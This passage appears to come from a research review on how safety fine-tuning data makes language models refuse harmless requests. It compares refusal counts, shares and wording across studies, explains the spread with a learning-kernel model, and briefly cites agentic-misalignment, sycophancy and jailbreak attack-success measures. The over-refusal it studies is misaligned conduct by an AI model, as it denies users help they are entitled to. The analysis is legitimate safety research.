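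A likely reason is that not every example in a safety dataset is a refusal. In one example that the DataRx method ranked near the bottom, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe response goes along with the idea. The size of a safety dataset is therefore only a rough guide to how many refusals it contains.

### Refusals written by the model itself

All the safety data so far came from other models or existing collections. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained models on their own responses to existing prompts. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times. Three safety classifiers then voted on whether each response was harmful.

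The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses, and paired each with one of the model's own harmless responses. They then trained the model on half of these pairs (1,194). One version used the prompts with the highest rate of harmful responses, and another used a random half.

To measure over-refusal, they used one set of plain harmless prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, in which role-play or an imaginary scenario surrounds an innocent request. They also trained versions of the model on mixed data, where harmful prompts alternated with harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak. The model itself had written the answers to these harmless prompts.

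| Training data | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusal, jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts (WildJailbreak) | Refusal, jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts (WildGuardMix) | Refusal, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
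| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on the harmful prompts alone made the model refuse about four in five harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A control version, trained on the same number of plain harmless prompts, refused only eight to ten percentage points more of these prompts than the original model did, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar jump for Qwen3-8B, whose over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74% after training on its own refusals.

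The training sets for the mixed versions contained the same harmful prompts and responses in the same order, but these made up 50% of the data instead of 100%. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell by 29 to 49 percentage points, and the attack success rate rose by three to five points. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same change lowered the refusal rate on these harmless prompts from 90–94% to 52–72%.

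The number of refusal examples alone therefore does not determine how much a model over-refuses. But besides lowering the share of refusals, the added examples were harmless prompts of the same kind as those in the test, so they may have taught the model to tell these prompts from real jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues did not try mixing in ordinary harmless prompts, which would have helped separate this effect from simple dilution of the refusals. The mixed versions also received twice as many training examples.

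The choice of harmful prompts also affected over-refusal. Both mixed versions had the same number and share of harmful prompts, but the one with the hardest prompts refused 49% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 30% for the one with a random selection. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of harmful prompts teaches the model to make finer distinctions.

### Changing the share while the count stays fixed

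Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, came across the question of data proportions by accident while building Manacá-1B, a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. For its safety training, they used SFT on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data, which originally made up about 49% of the mixture.

To make the model safer, they increased the harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 and produced 1,539 refusals from them. They kept the general data at 200 examples, so its share fell to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled to 50% on a test of 34 harmless requests, but two further versions reduced it.

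| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General data | Refusals' share of the mix | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 82% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 45% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 44% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The original increase in over-refusal could have come from the number of refusal examples or their share of the training data, since both had grown. The change from v2 to v3 helps distinguish the two because the researchers added only general data, which lowered the share of refusals without changing their number. v3 refused fewer than half as many harmless requests as v2.

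v3 still mistakenly refused some requests, such as how to support a friend in crisis. For v4, the researchers added more helpful answers and repeated good responses to such situations. Mistaken refusals fell from eight to four, although the share of refusals in the training data hardly changed. The improvement is uncertain because there were so few test requests, but it suggests that relevant harmless examples can help more than their number would imply.

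Menezes and colleagues then ran a more controlled test, called a composition scan. They trained six models on mixtures with the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and changed only the amount of general data. The graph's horizontal axis shows general data as a percentage of the whole mixture, from 10% to 60%, so the share of refusals falls from left to right.

If $g$ is the fraction of general data, the size of the mixture and the refusals' share are

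$$N = \frac{1{,}539 + 280}{1-g}, \qquad \text{refusal share} = \frac{1{,}539}{N} \approx 0.85\,(1-g)$$

The table below uses these formulas to convert the axis values into counts and shares. It omits the 20% mixture, whose over-refusal rate lay between those at 10% and 30%. The rate at 30% follows from a combined score that Menezes and colleagues report.

| General data (horizontal axis) | General examples | Whole mixture | Refusals' share | Safety score | Over-refusal |
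|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 2,021 | 76% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 30% | 780 | 2,599 | 59% | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 1,213 | 3,032 | 51% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 1,819 | 3,638 | 42% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 2,729 | 4,548 | 34% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Refusals of the 34 harmless requests fell from 11 to 2 as general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mixture, then rose to 4 at 60%. Menezes and colleagues favour a mixture with about 40% general data, but they treat the result as exploratory because they trained on each mixture only once and the tests were small.

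The rise at 60% is probably noise. The v4 model, with 48% general data and the same refusals and helpful answers, also refused four of the 34 requests, while the scan models refused three at 40% and two at 50%. So runs with similar mixtures can differ by as much as the apparent rise.

The larger fall from 11 refusals to two is harder to attribute to chance, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the share. The 60% mixture is more than twice as large as the 10% one, and each model trained for three passes, so the 60% model received more than twice as much training. Extra practice at answering ordinary requests may have reduced refusals, as well as the dilution of the refusal data.

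A larger test of v4 confirms that a model can learn from 1,539 refusals without refusing too much. In that test, v4 refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests and handled 97.2% of 218 harmful ones safely. Menezes and colleagues did not repeat the whole scan on these larger tests, so the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

### When over-refusal falls as the data grows

Over-refusal can also decrease for one kind of harmless request while increasing for another. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this with Omni-Mol, a chemistry model that takes text and, optionally, a graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds. They built a dataset of 3,702 examples: harmful requests about hazardous molecules, legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks with safe molecules.

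They measured over-refusal separately on the two harmless parts. ORR-A is the refusal rate on legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, and ORR-U is the rate on ordinary tasks, here requests for experimental procedures with safe molecules. When they trained on larger parts of the dataset, ORR-A generally fell while ORR-U rose. Attack success began to level off at about 2,000 examples.

The results on the full training set of 3,052 examples show how unequal these changes were:

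| Measure | Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORR-A (legitimate requests, hazardous molecules) | Text only | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| ORR-A | Text and graph | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| ORR-U (ordinary requests, safe molecules) | Text only | 0.0% | 15.6% |
| ORR-U | Text and graph | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The model became slightly more willing to discuss hazardous molecules for legitimate purposes, but it began refusing ordinary requests it had always answered. Averaging the two measures would have hidden this. The ordinary requests and many of the harmful ones ask for laboratory procedures, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that refusals spread to prompts the model processes in similar ways.

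The effect also depended on the model. When Wang and colleagues applied the same method to another chemistry model, ReactXT, its ORR-U rose from 0.8% to 37.7% with text-only input, more than twice the rate for Omni-Mol.

These experiments used subsets of a dataset that contained both harmless and harmful examples. If the proportions stayed roughly the same, the number of refusals grew but their share did not. ContraSafe-VL, where over-refusal peaked at 20,000 examples, also mixes safe and unsafe requests.

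### What the studies support about count and share

The evidence is fairly consistent that over-refusal falls when refusals make up a smaller share of the training data. In both Self-Mined Hardness and the Manacá-1B study, adding harmless examples while keeping the number of refusals fixed greatly reduced over-refusal. Self-Mined Hardness provides the best evidence for partly self-generated data, since the model wrote all the responses. Neither study kept the amount of training fixed, so the smaller share of refusals may not be the only cause.

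The effect of adding more examples is clearest when the composition of the data stays the same. Li and colleagues also measured over-refusal when they compared 2,400-example samples with full datasets. TRIDENT-Edge and TRIDENT-Core have no examples meant to prevent over-refusal, while WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that look dangerous. All this data came from other models or existing collections.

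| Dataset | Examples | XSTest over-refusal, LLaMA | XSTest over-refusal, Qwen | Average over five tests, LLaMA | Average over five tests, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 56.4% | 33.6% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 59.2% | 41.2% | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 57.6% | 37.6% | 47.8% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 64.4% | 43.2% | 50.7% | 37.4% |
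| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 12.4% | 8.8% | 36.8% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 6.4% | 6.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

With the two TRIDENT datasets, using around eight to eleven times as much data raised over-refusal on XSTest by three to eight points, while the average over all five tests changed by between −3 and +5 points. These changes are much smaller than those in the experiments that added harmless examples. With WildJailbreak, over-refusal fell on both models when they were trained on the full dataset, which contained over a hundred times as much data. Adding refusals therefore does not have to increase over-refusal if the number of harmless examples grows too.

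These comparisons start at 2,400 examples, so they don't rule out a strong effect of count at smaller sizes. Bianchi et al. and Pham et al. found over-refusal increasing between about 50 and 2,000 examples, but refusals' share of the data was rising too. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would start with a few dozen refusals and add more while keeping both their share and the amount of training fixed.

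Li and colleagues also built a dataset in which half of the 2,400 examples were harmless. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote harmless prompts to look more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them, then answered them. On the LLaMA model, average over-refusal was 27.7%, compared with 52.1% for the random TRIDENT-Edge sample of the same size. The safety score was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 97.7%. The number and share of harmful examples had both halved, and the researchers also selected the harmful prompts more carefully, so this result can't be attributed to any one change.

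The wording of refusals can matter even when the amounts of safety and general data are fixed. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. They trained some versions on responses that gave a stock refusal and then reasons, and others on the reasons alone. Removing the stock refusal raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

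A fixed limit on the share of refusals would be hard to justify. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, safety examples made up 9% of the largest mixture, yet over half of the responses to harmless test prompts showed exaggerated safety. In the Manacá-1B scan, the mixture with the least over-refusal contained 42% refusals, and the model trained on it refused two of 34 harmless requests. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that the limit depends on the base model, the wording of the refusals and how closely the harmless examples resemble harmful ones.

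## Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A model uses the same weights for every request, so an update that makes it refuse one request also changes its responses to others. The change is larger for requests the model processes similarly. This would explain why a model trained to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse one about killing a Python process, while its answers about hurricanes stay much the same.

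### The learning kernel

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* expresses this idea as an equation. The researchers consider only the first token of a response, because it largely settles whether the model will refuse. Suppose that one training step teaches the model the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The effect on another prompt, $x'$, is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

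The left side lists the change in log-probability of each token that could start the response to $x'$. On the right, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The other terms involve the logits, the raw scores a model gives possible tokens before converting them into probabilities. $G(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. In SFT it equals the predicted probabilities minus the target, so it is large while the model still tends to comply and shrinks as the model learns to refuse. $A(x')$ converts changes in the logits on $x'$ into changes in log-probability.

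$K(x',x)$ is the learning kernel, which carries the effect from one prompt to the other:

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\big(\nabla_\theta z(x)\big)^{\top}$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits, $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ records how each logit on $x$ responds to a small change in each weight, and $\top$ marks a transposed matrix. The kernel is large when the same weights affect both prompts in the same way. The researchers shorten the result to

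$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

Teaching the model to refuse $x$ makes it more likely to refuse another prompt $x'$, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts are.

For example, suppose a response can start only with "Sorry" or "Sure", the kernel is a single number, and every prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. If training on a harmful prompt raises its log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 4 in total, the log-odds of refusal for any other prompt rise by 4 times its similarity to the harmful one.

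| Prompt (invented figures) | Similarity to harmful prompt | Refusal before | Rise in log-odds | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompt | 1.0 | 20% | 4.0 | 93% |
| Harmless look-alike | 0.8 | 5% | 3.2 | 56% |
| Ordinary request | 0.1 | 5% | 0.4 | 7% |

The log-odds of the look-alike start at $\log(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$ and rise to 0.26, which is a probability of 56%.

Training on helpful answers has the opposite effect. Suppose the developers also train on a helpful answer to a second look-alike, which lowers that prompt's log-odds of refusal by 2. If this prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to the first look-alike and 0.8 to the harmful prompt, refusal drops from 56% to 18% on the first look-alike and from 93% to 73% on the harmful prompt. A helpful answer to an ordinary request, with a similarity of 0.1 to both, would lower the original rates only to 51% and 92%. Closely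 related harmless examples therefore reduce over-refusal the most, but they also weaken refusals of harmful prompts the most. Gupta and colleagues saw both effects when they mixed harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts into their training data.

### Measured similarity

The full kernel of a large model is too big to compute, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimates it from the most likely tokens and a subset of the weights. The paper summarises each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and divides this by the norm of $K(x',x')$. It then tracks the average of this ratio during safety training for 25 toxic and 25 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca.

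The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts remained particularly high and fairly stable throughout. Ordinary SFT therefore taught the model to refuse without making it process the two kinds of prompt more differently. However, because a norm is never negative, it measures how strongly one prompt affects another, not whether the effect favours refusal.

The researchers measured the probability of refusal by adding up the probabilities of a list of stock refusals. For a question about eliminating jobs at a company and another about "terminating people I don't like", this probability rose and fell together during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a request to describe a hurricane reached a refusal probability of about 10% in the early and middle stages, though the probability for this request changed little in two larger models.

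Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested the direction more directly. For a harmless look-alike, they define a refusal margin $m$, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful answer. After one training step on harmful prompts,

$$m(\theta - \eta \bar g) - m(\theta) \approx \eta \,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g \rangle$$

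where $\bar g$ is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are the gradients for refusing and answering the look-alike. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The margin grows if the harmful gradient lies closer to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat it did. Gradients from plainly harmless prompts had little in common with those from harmful ones.

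This helps explain why a model can refuse harmless look-alikes even when its training data includes correct answers to them. Harmful examples have similar gradients, so their effects add up, while the gradients of look-alikes are more scattered. The formula covers only the step on harmful examples, and enough helpful examples can still outweigh its effect.

It is unclear how well models can tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. In Chen and colleagues' plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal activity, the two kinds of prompt looked distinct at layer 13 and overlapped more in deeper layers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* split the activations of XSTest prompts into two clusters and matched the clusters to the toxic and seemingly toxic labels. Accuracy stayed below 76% at every layer, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group. Clustering finds the split without using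 labels, so a classifier trained on them might do better.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

To reduce refusals of harmless requests, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a short training stage, called contrastive refinement, before safety training. At a middle layer, this stage pushes the activations of toxic prompts away from those of prompts that only seem toxic, and pulls activations of the same kind of prompt together. The researchers used 500 toxic prompts and the 250 safe XSTest prompts for this stage. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with safe responses from GPT-4o.

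The measured similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially. The paper also offers a proof that separating the activations must reduce the kernel, but one step treats a lower bound as an upper bound, so the support for the method is only experimental.

On LLaMA-3-8B, compliance with the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal test, rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, compliance rose from 72% to 83% and the share of safe responses from 72% to 81%. XSTest scores also rose, but the contrastive stage had used the same prompts. The method also reduced general ability somewhat, lowering LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%.

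As a comparison, the researchers skipped the contrastive stage and added the 250 harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the safety training data. LLaMA-3-8B's compliance on OR-Bench stayed at 59%. But those examples made up only about 1% of the mixture, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of matched harmless data in larger proportions.

### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to the wording of harmful training prompts. One prompt asks for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Most of its words are harmless, but training pairs them all with a refusal. A refusal trigger is the harmless wording that remains when the harmful part is removed, in this case a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

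Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o extract these triggers from harmful training prompts and checked that it would answer each one. They then had it write three increasingly loose rewordings, the last of which could drop any detail, such as the filing cabinet. They trained an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B on the harmful prompts paired with refusals and tested it on the triggers.

The original model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96.4% of the loosest rewordings. When harmless data made up 80% of the loss weight, the model refused 71.4% of the triggers and, from the closest rewordings to the loosest, 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. Over-refusal therefore fell as the wording moved further from the harmful prompts, as expected from the learning kernel.

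Xue and colleagues then used the triggers to make 248 harmless training examples, and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions:

| Test | Original model | With Alpaca | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary chat requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusal of school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusal of hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
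| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal, though not to the original level, with about a ninetieth as many examples. Attack success was two to seven points higher than with Alpaca. The Alpaca baseline may have been unusually weak. It is strange for a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions to refuse nearly all mathematics problems, and Bianchi and colleagues saw no such collapse in general ability with a similar amount of Alpaca data.

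Another comparison avoids that problem. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from looser rewordings of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The benefit therefore came from matching the harmless examples closely to the harmful ones, which again made the model somewhat less safe.

The matched data reduces safety more with reinforcement learning. Attack success on HEx-PHI was 9.7% with the matched data and 0.3% with Alpaca. On a set of harmless requests from JailbreakBench, the refusal rate was 18% with the matched data and 67% with Alpaca. All these rates come from searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A response that declined in other words would count as a successful attack, so some of the measured loss of safety may not be real.

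### Refusals, reasons and fixed openings

The wording of the responses matters as well as the wording of the prompts. Kim and Kim repeated their comparison of stock refusals and reasons with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the responses, which came from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset, so the trained models did not make this data. The figures below show how often the models complied with harmless XSTest prompts, where higher is better.

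| Safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | Llama-3.1-8B, both | Qwen2.5-7B, refusal only | Qwen2.5-7B, reasons only | Qwen2.5-7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% | 31% | 65% | 37% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% | 28% | 66% | 39% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% | 24% | 55% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% | 20% | 54% | 34% |

If the general data stayed at 1,024 examples, the safety data's share of the mixture grew from 20% to 67%. Llama's compliance fell by two-thirds when it was trained on bare refusals but hardly changed when it was trained on responses that gave reasons, so the effect of adding safety data depends heavily on what the responses contain.

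Length does not explain the difference. Reasons cut to a single sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, gave 74% compliance on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 48% for the refusals. Reasons that named the requested action gave 80% compliance, compared with 66% for generic reasons.

A fixed opening can make a model comply with fewer harmless requests even when the opening doesn't express a refusal. When Kim and Kim started every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reasons, Llama's compliance with harmless prompts dropped from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% with fifteen varied refusal statements and 39% with one fixed style. The learning kernel may explain why. If all safety examples start with the same token, their updates all raise the probability of that token, and the effects add up across prompts.

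Kim and Kim also tested whether a single word can become a cue for refusal. They added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose prompts contained a chosen word, and the other responses gave only reasons. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with 50 harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance on the other words barely changed, except for "money". Compliance with the "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose, so the effect was not entirely specific to the chosen word.

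Removing the refusal statement from the training data reduced safety only slightly. With 256 examples, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose by four percentage points on MaliciousInstruct but fell from an average of 21% to 20% on four harder sets that included jailbreaks. Safety sometimes fell more in other models. With 512 examples, Mistral-7B complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests when trained on reasons alone, compared with 3% when its data also contained refusal statements.

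### Self-made refusals for one topic

In these experiments, other models wrote or rewrote much of the data. *Safety for Whom?* tests training on responses that the model wrote itself. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual political questions. They built about 40,000 harmful political prompts that varied in subtopic, length and the kind of person asking, and instructed Qwen3-8B to write the refusals, as in ThinkSafe.

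With one attempt per prompt, the safety classifier WildGuard detected no refusal for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. Dropping these prompts loses the requests that are hardest to get the model to refuse. The failure rate is much higher than in ThinkSafe, where the filter removed at most 4.8% of the Qwen3 models' responses to harmful prompts. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B did not initially treat political persuasion as harmful, and refused only 9.47% of such test requests. The filters also differ, because responses here had to be classified as refusals, whereas ThinkSafe's only had to be classified as safe.

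The researchers used two methods to supply refusals for prompts that lacked one. In the first, they retried the failed prompts with new samples and a stronger instruction, which left only 79 (0.20%) without a refusal. In the second, called grafting, they attached a general refusal that the model had written for a different prompt. The paper doesn't rank the methods by their results after training, so the value of supplying the missing refusals remains unproven.

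After four training passes over the refusals completed by retries, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political requests. Its training data covered only politics, but its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so the low rate of unsafe responses is poor evidence that the model had learned to recognise harm in general.

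To reduce over-refusal, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless SafeChain prompts, with a training loss that penalised any departure from the original model's probabilities on them. One version used SafeChain's own answers, and the other used answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and WildGuard checked. After four passes, the XSTest refusal rate was 5.2% with the self-written answers and 15.2% with SafeChain's when the refusals in training came from single attempts. With grafted refusals, the rates were 4.4% and 25.2%. Unsafe responses rose modestly.

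The two sets share nearly all their prompts, but one has both a different author and an extra check, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Chance may also have contributed. The researchers trained three recipes with two random seeds each, and XSTest refusals differed by up to eight points between runs of the same recipe.

They also wrote pairs of prompts, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. After they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts, with the model's own answers, to the training data, the model refused 4.16% of the harmless prompts in 1,539 separate test pairs, down from 32.94%.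 It refused 87.72% of the harmful prompts in those pairs, down from 91.88%.

This improvement was largely limited to the harmless test partners. In a later comparison after 12 passes, training on checked answers to the harmless boundary prompts lowered refusals on these partners from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. The same change in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lowered refusals on the harmless test partners from 82.0% to 28.7% and hardly affected XSTest refusals.

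The results after 12 passes, averaged over two seeds except for the original model, show what happened to general safety:

| Training data | Harmful political requests refused | Unsafe responses, general tests | XSTest refusals | Harmless test partners refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | – |
| Refusals completed by retries | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
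| Single-attempt refusals and self-made answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals, SafeChain answers and boundary prompts | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

When over-refusal fell to 3–9%, unsafe responses on the general tests rose back to 19–21%, not far below the original rate. Most of the apparent safety gain outside politics therefore came from a general tendency to refuse. The rows also differ in how the researchers completed the refusals, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. ThinkSafe trained the same model on a broad range of harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, and reached about 5.6% unsafe responses on the same three benchmarks, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

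Training for longer did not remove the trade-off. Over up to 12 passes through the training data, later versions of the model often refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe responses, though not in every run. In runs with SafeChain data, the unsafe rate differed by an average of 11 percentage points between the best and worst versions, compared with about half a point in runs on refusals alone. When training stops can therefore matter as much as some changes to the data.

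### What it costs to narrow the boundary

The next table gives the changes in percentage points. The models and tests differ, so it can't rank the methods exactly.

| Change to the training data | Model | Change in over-refusal | Rise in harmful requests answered or not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons without a stock refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | −32 (XSTest) | 4 (MaliciousInstruct) |
| Matched harmless prompts instead of Alpaca | Llama-3-8B, uncensored | −41 (OR-Bench) | 7 (SORRY-Bench) |
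| Self-made answers instead of SafeChain's | Qwen3-8B | −10 (XSTest) | "modest" (general tests) |
| Harmless boundary prompts | Qwen3-8B | −29 (harmless test partners) | 4 (harmful test partners) |

All these changes reduced over-refusal far more than they reduced safety on the tests shown. Removing stock refusals is the simplest, since it needs no new prompts. Boundary prompts give the most precise control, but each set works only near its own topic, so a general assistant would need sets for many kinds of harm.

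A model can supply much of this harmless data itself if it does so before safety training. *Safety for Whom?* also generated harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. The original Qwen3-8B gave acceptable answers to all but 63 of the 12,018 prompts. After training on political refusals, it would probably have failed on many more, and a filter that keeps only helpful answers would then have removed the prompts the model most needed to learn from.

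## Why more data or more training can lower performance

Scores sometimes fall after levelling off. In the size experiments described earlier, SIGMA's average misalignment rate rose from 1.1% with two task-writing runs per scenario to 3.8% with eight. SAO's raw win rate fell from 74% with 10,000 examples to about 72% with more, and the ContraSafe-VL safety score fell from 96.73% at 30,000 examples to 96.40% at 50,000. Small drops like these can occur by chance, so only drops larger than chance variation need another explanation.

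### Are the reported drops real?

A test uses a limited number of responses, so the same model would score slightly differently if the testers ran it again. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent responses, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors is unremarkable.

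Zhang and colleagues ran each of SIGMA's three Agentic Misalignment scenarios 300 times. The rise of 2.7 points is nearly four times the standard error of 0.7 points for the combined scenarios, so random variation in the sampled responses can't explain it. But every run of a scenario starts from the same situation, so this calculation covers only three situations.

SIGMA's other tests show little sign of a decline. Over the same range, the harm score on AgentHarm improved slightly, while the result on InstrumentalEval worsened by two scenarios out of 76. On a sycophancy test, where the user challenges the model's answer, the share of questions that ended with a correct answer fell from 87.8% to 86.3%, or about one standard error.

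The SAO drop is weaker evidence. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the drop. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because every model answered the same prompts. But the length-controlled win rate that Yin and colleagues report rose over the same range, so the drop is little evidence that the answers got worse.

For ContraSafe-VL, a dip of 0.33 points at this level would need about 24,000 test responses per model to reach two standard errors. The score recovered on the full dataset, which also suggests that the dip was noise.

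Sampling error is only part of the problem. Training depends on random choices such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same recipe produce different models. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the variance of the difference between two single runs is

$$2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \text{SE}^2$$

More test responses shrink the second term but not the first. One run per dataset size is not enough to estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. A value of just 0.8 points would bring SIGMA's rise within two standard errors. A value that large is quite possible, given that XSTest refusals in *Safety for Whom?* differed by up to eight points between runs of the same recipe.

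Singling out the dataset with two runs per scenario also exaggerates the rise, because it had the best score of the four, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The two larger datasets differ by only half a point. SIGMA's drop could be real, but a lucky score for the two-run dataset would explain it just as well.

### Too many passes over narrow data

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a drop too large to dismiss in this way when they trained a model for five passes over its data instead of two. Their method, COPSD, works on models that take images as input. It first uses SFT to produce a teacher. The student then writes its own answers, and the teacher, whose prompt contains a set of safety rules, scores every token.

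In the teacher's 5,000 training examples, the answers to general prompts come from the original model itself. For safety prompts, Wen and colleagues took answers from three much larger models, kept the ones a judge preferred, and had the original model rewrite them in its own style.

The Qwen3-VL-4B student scored 77.76% for safety on BeaverTails-V, a set of requests with images, when its teacher was trained for two passes, but 55.69% when its teacher was trained for five. The score is a win rate against the original model, so 50% means no improvement, and the three extra passes eliminated about four-fifths of the gain. The drop of 22 points is far larger than the standard error, which would be below five points even in a test with only 200 requests.

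The most obvious possible cause is overfitting. The model learns features peculiar to the training set, so its results on new requests get worse while its results on the training data improve. In SFT, the training loss keeps falling as the model learns the exact wording of its examples, long after it has learned what they have in common. Overfitting starts sooner when the dataset is small or repetitive.

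Wen and colleagues attribute the five-pass result to overfitting and a loss of diversity, but their measurements are less clear-cut. When they sampled 16 responses to each of 50 questions, the five-pass teacher's responses were still fairly long and varied, while its student's had become much less diverse. The damage therefore showed up mainly in the student. A rising loss on examples held out of the teacher's training would be more direct evidence of overfitting.

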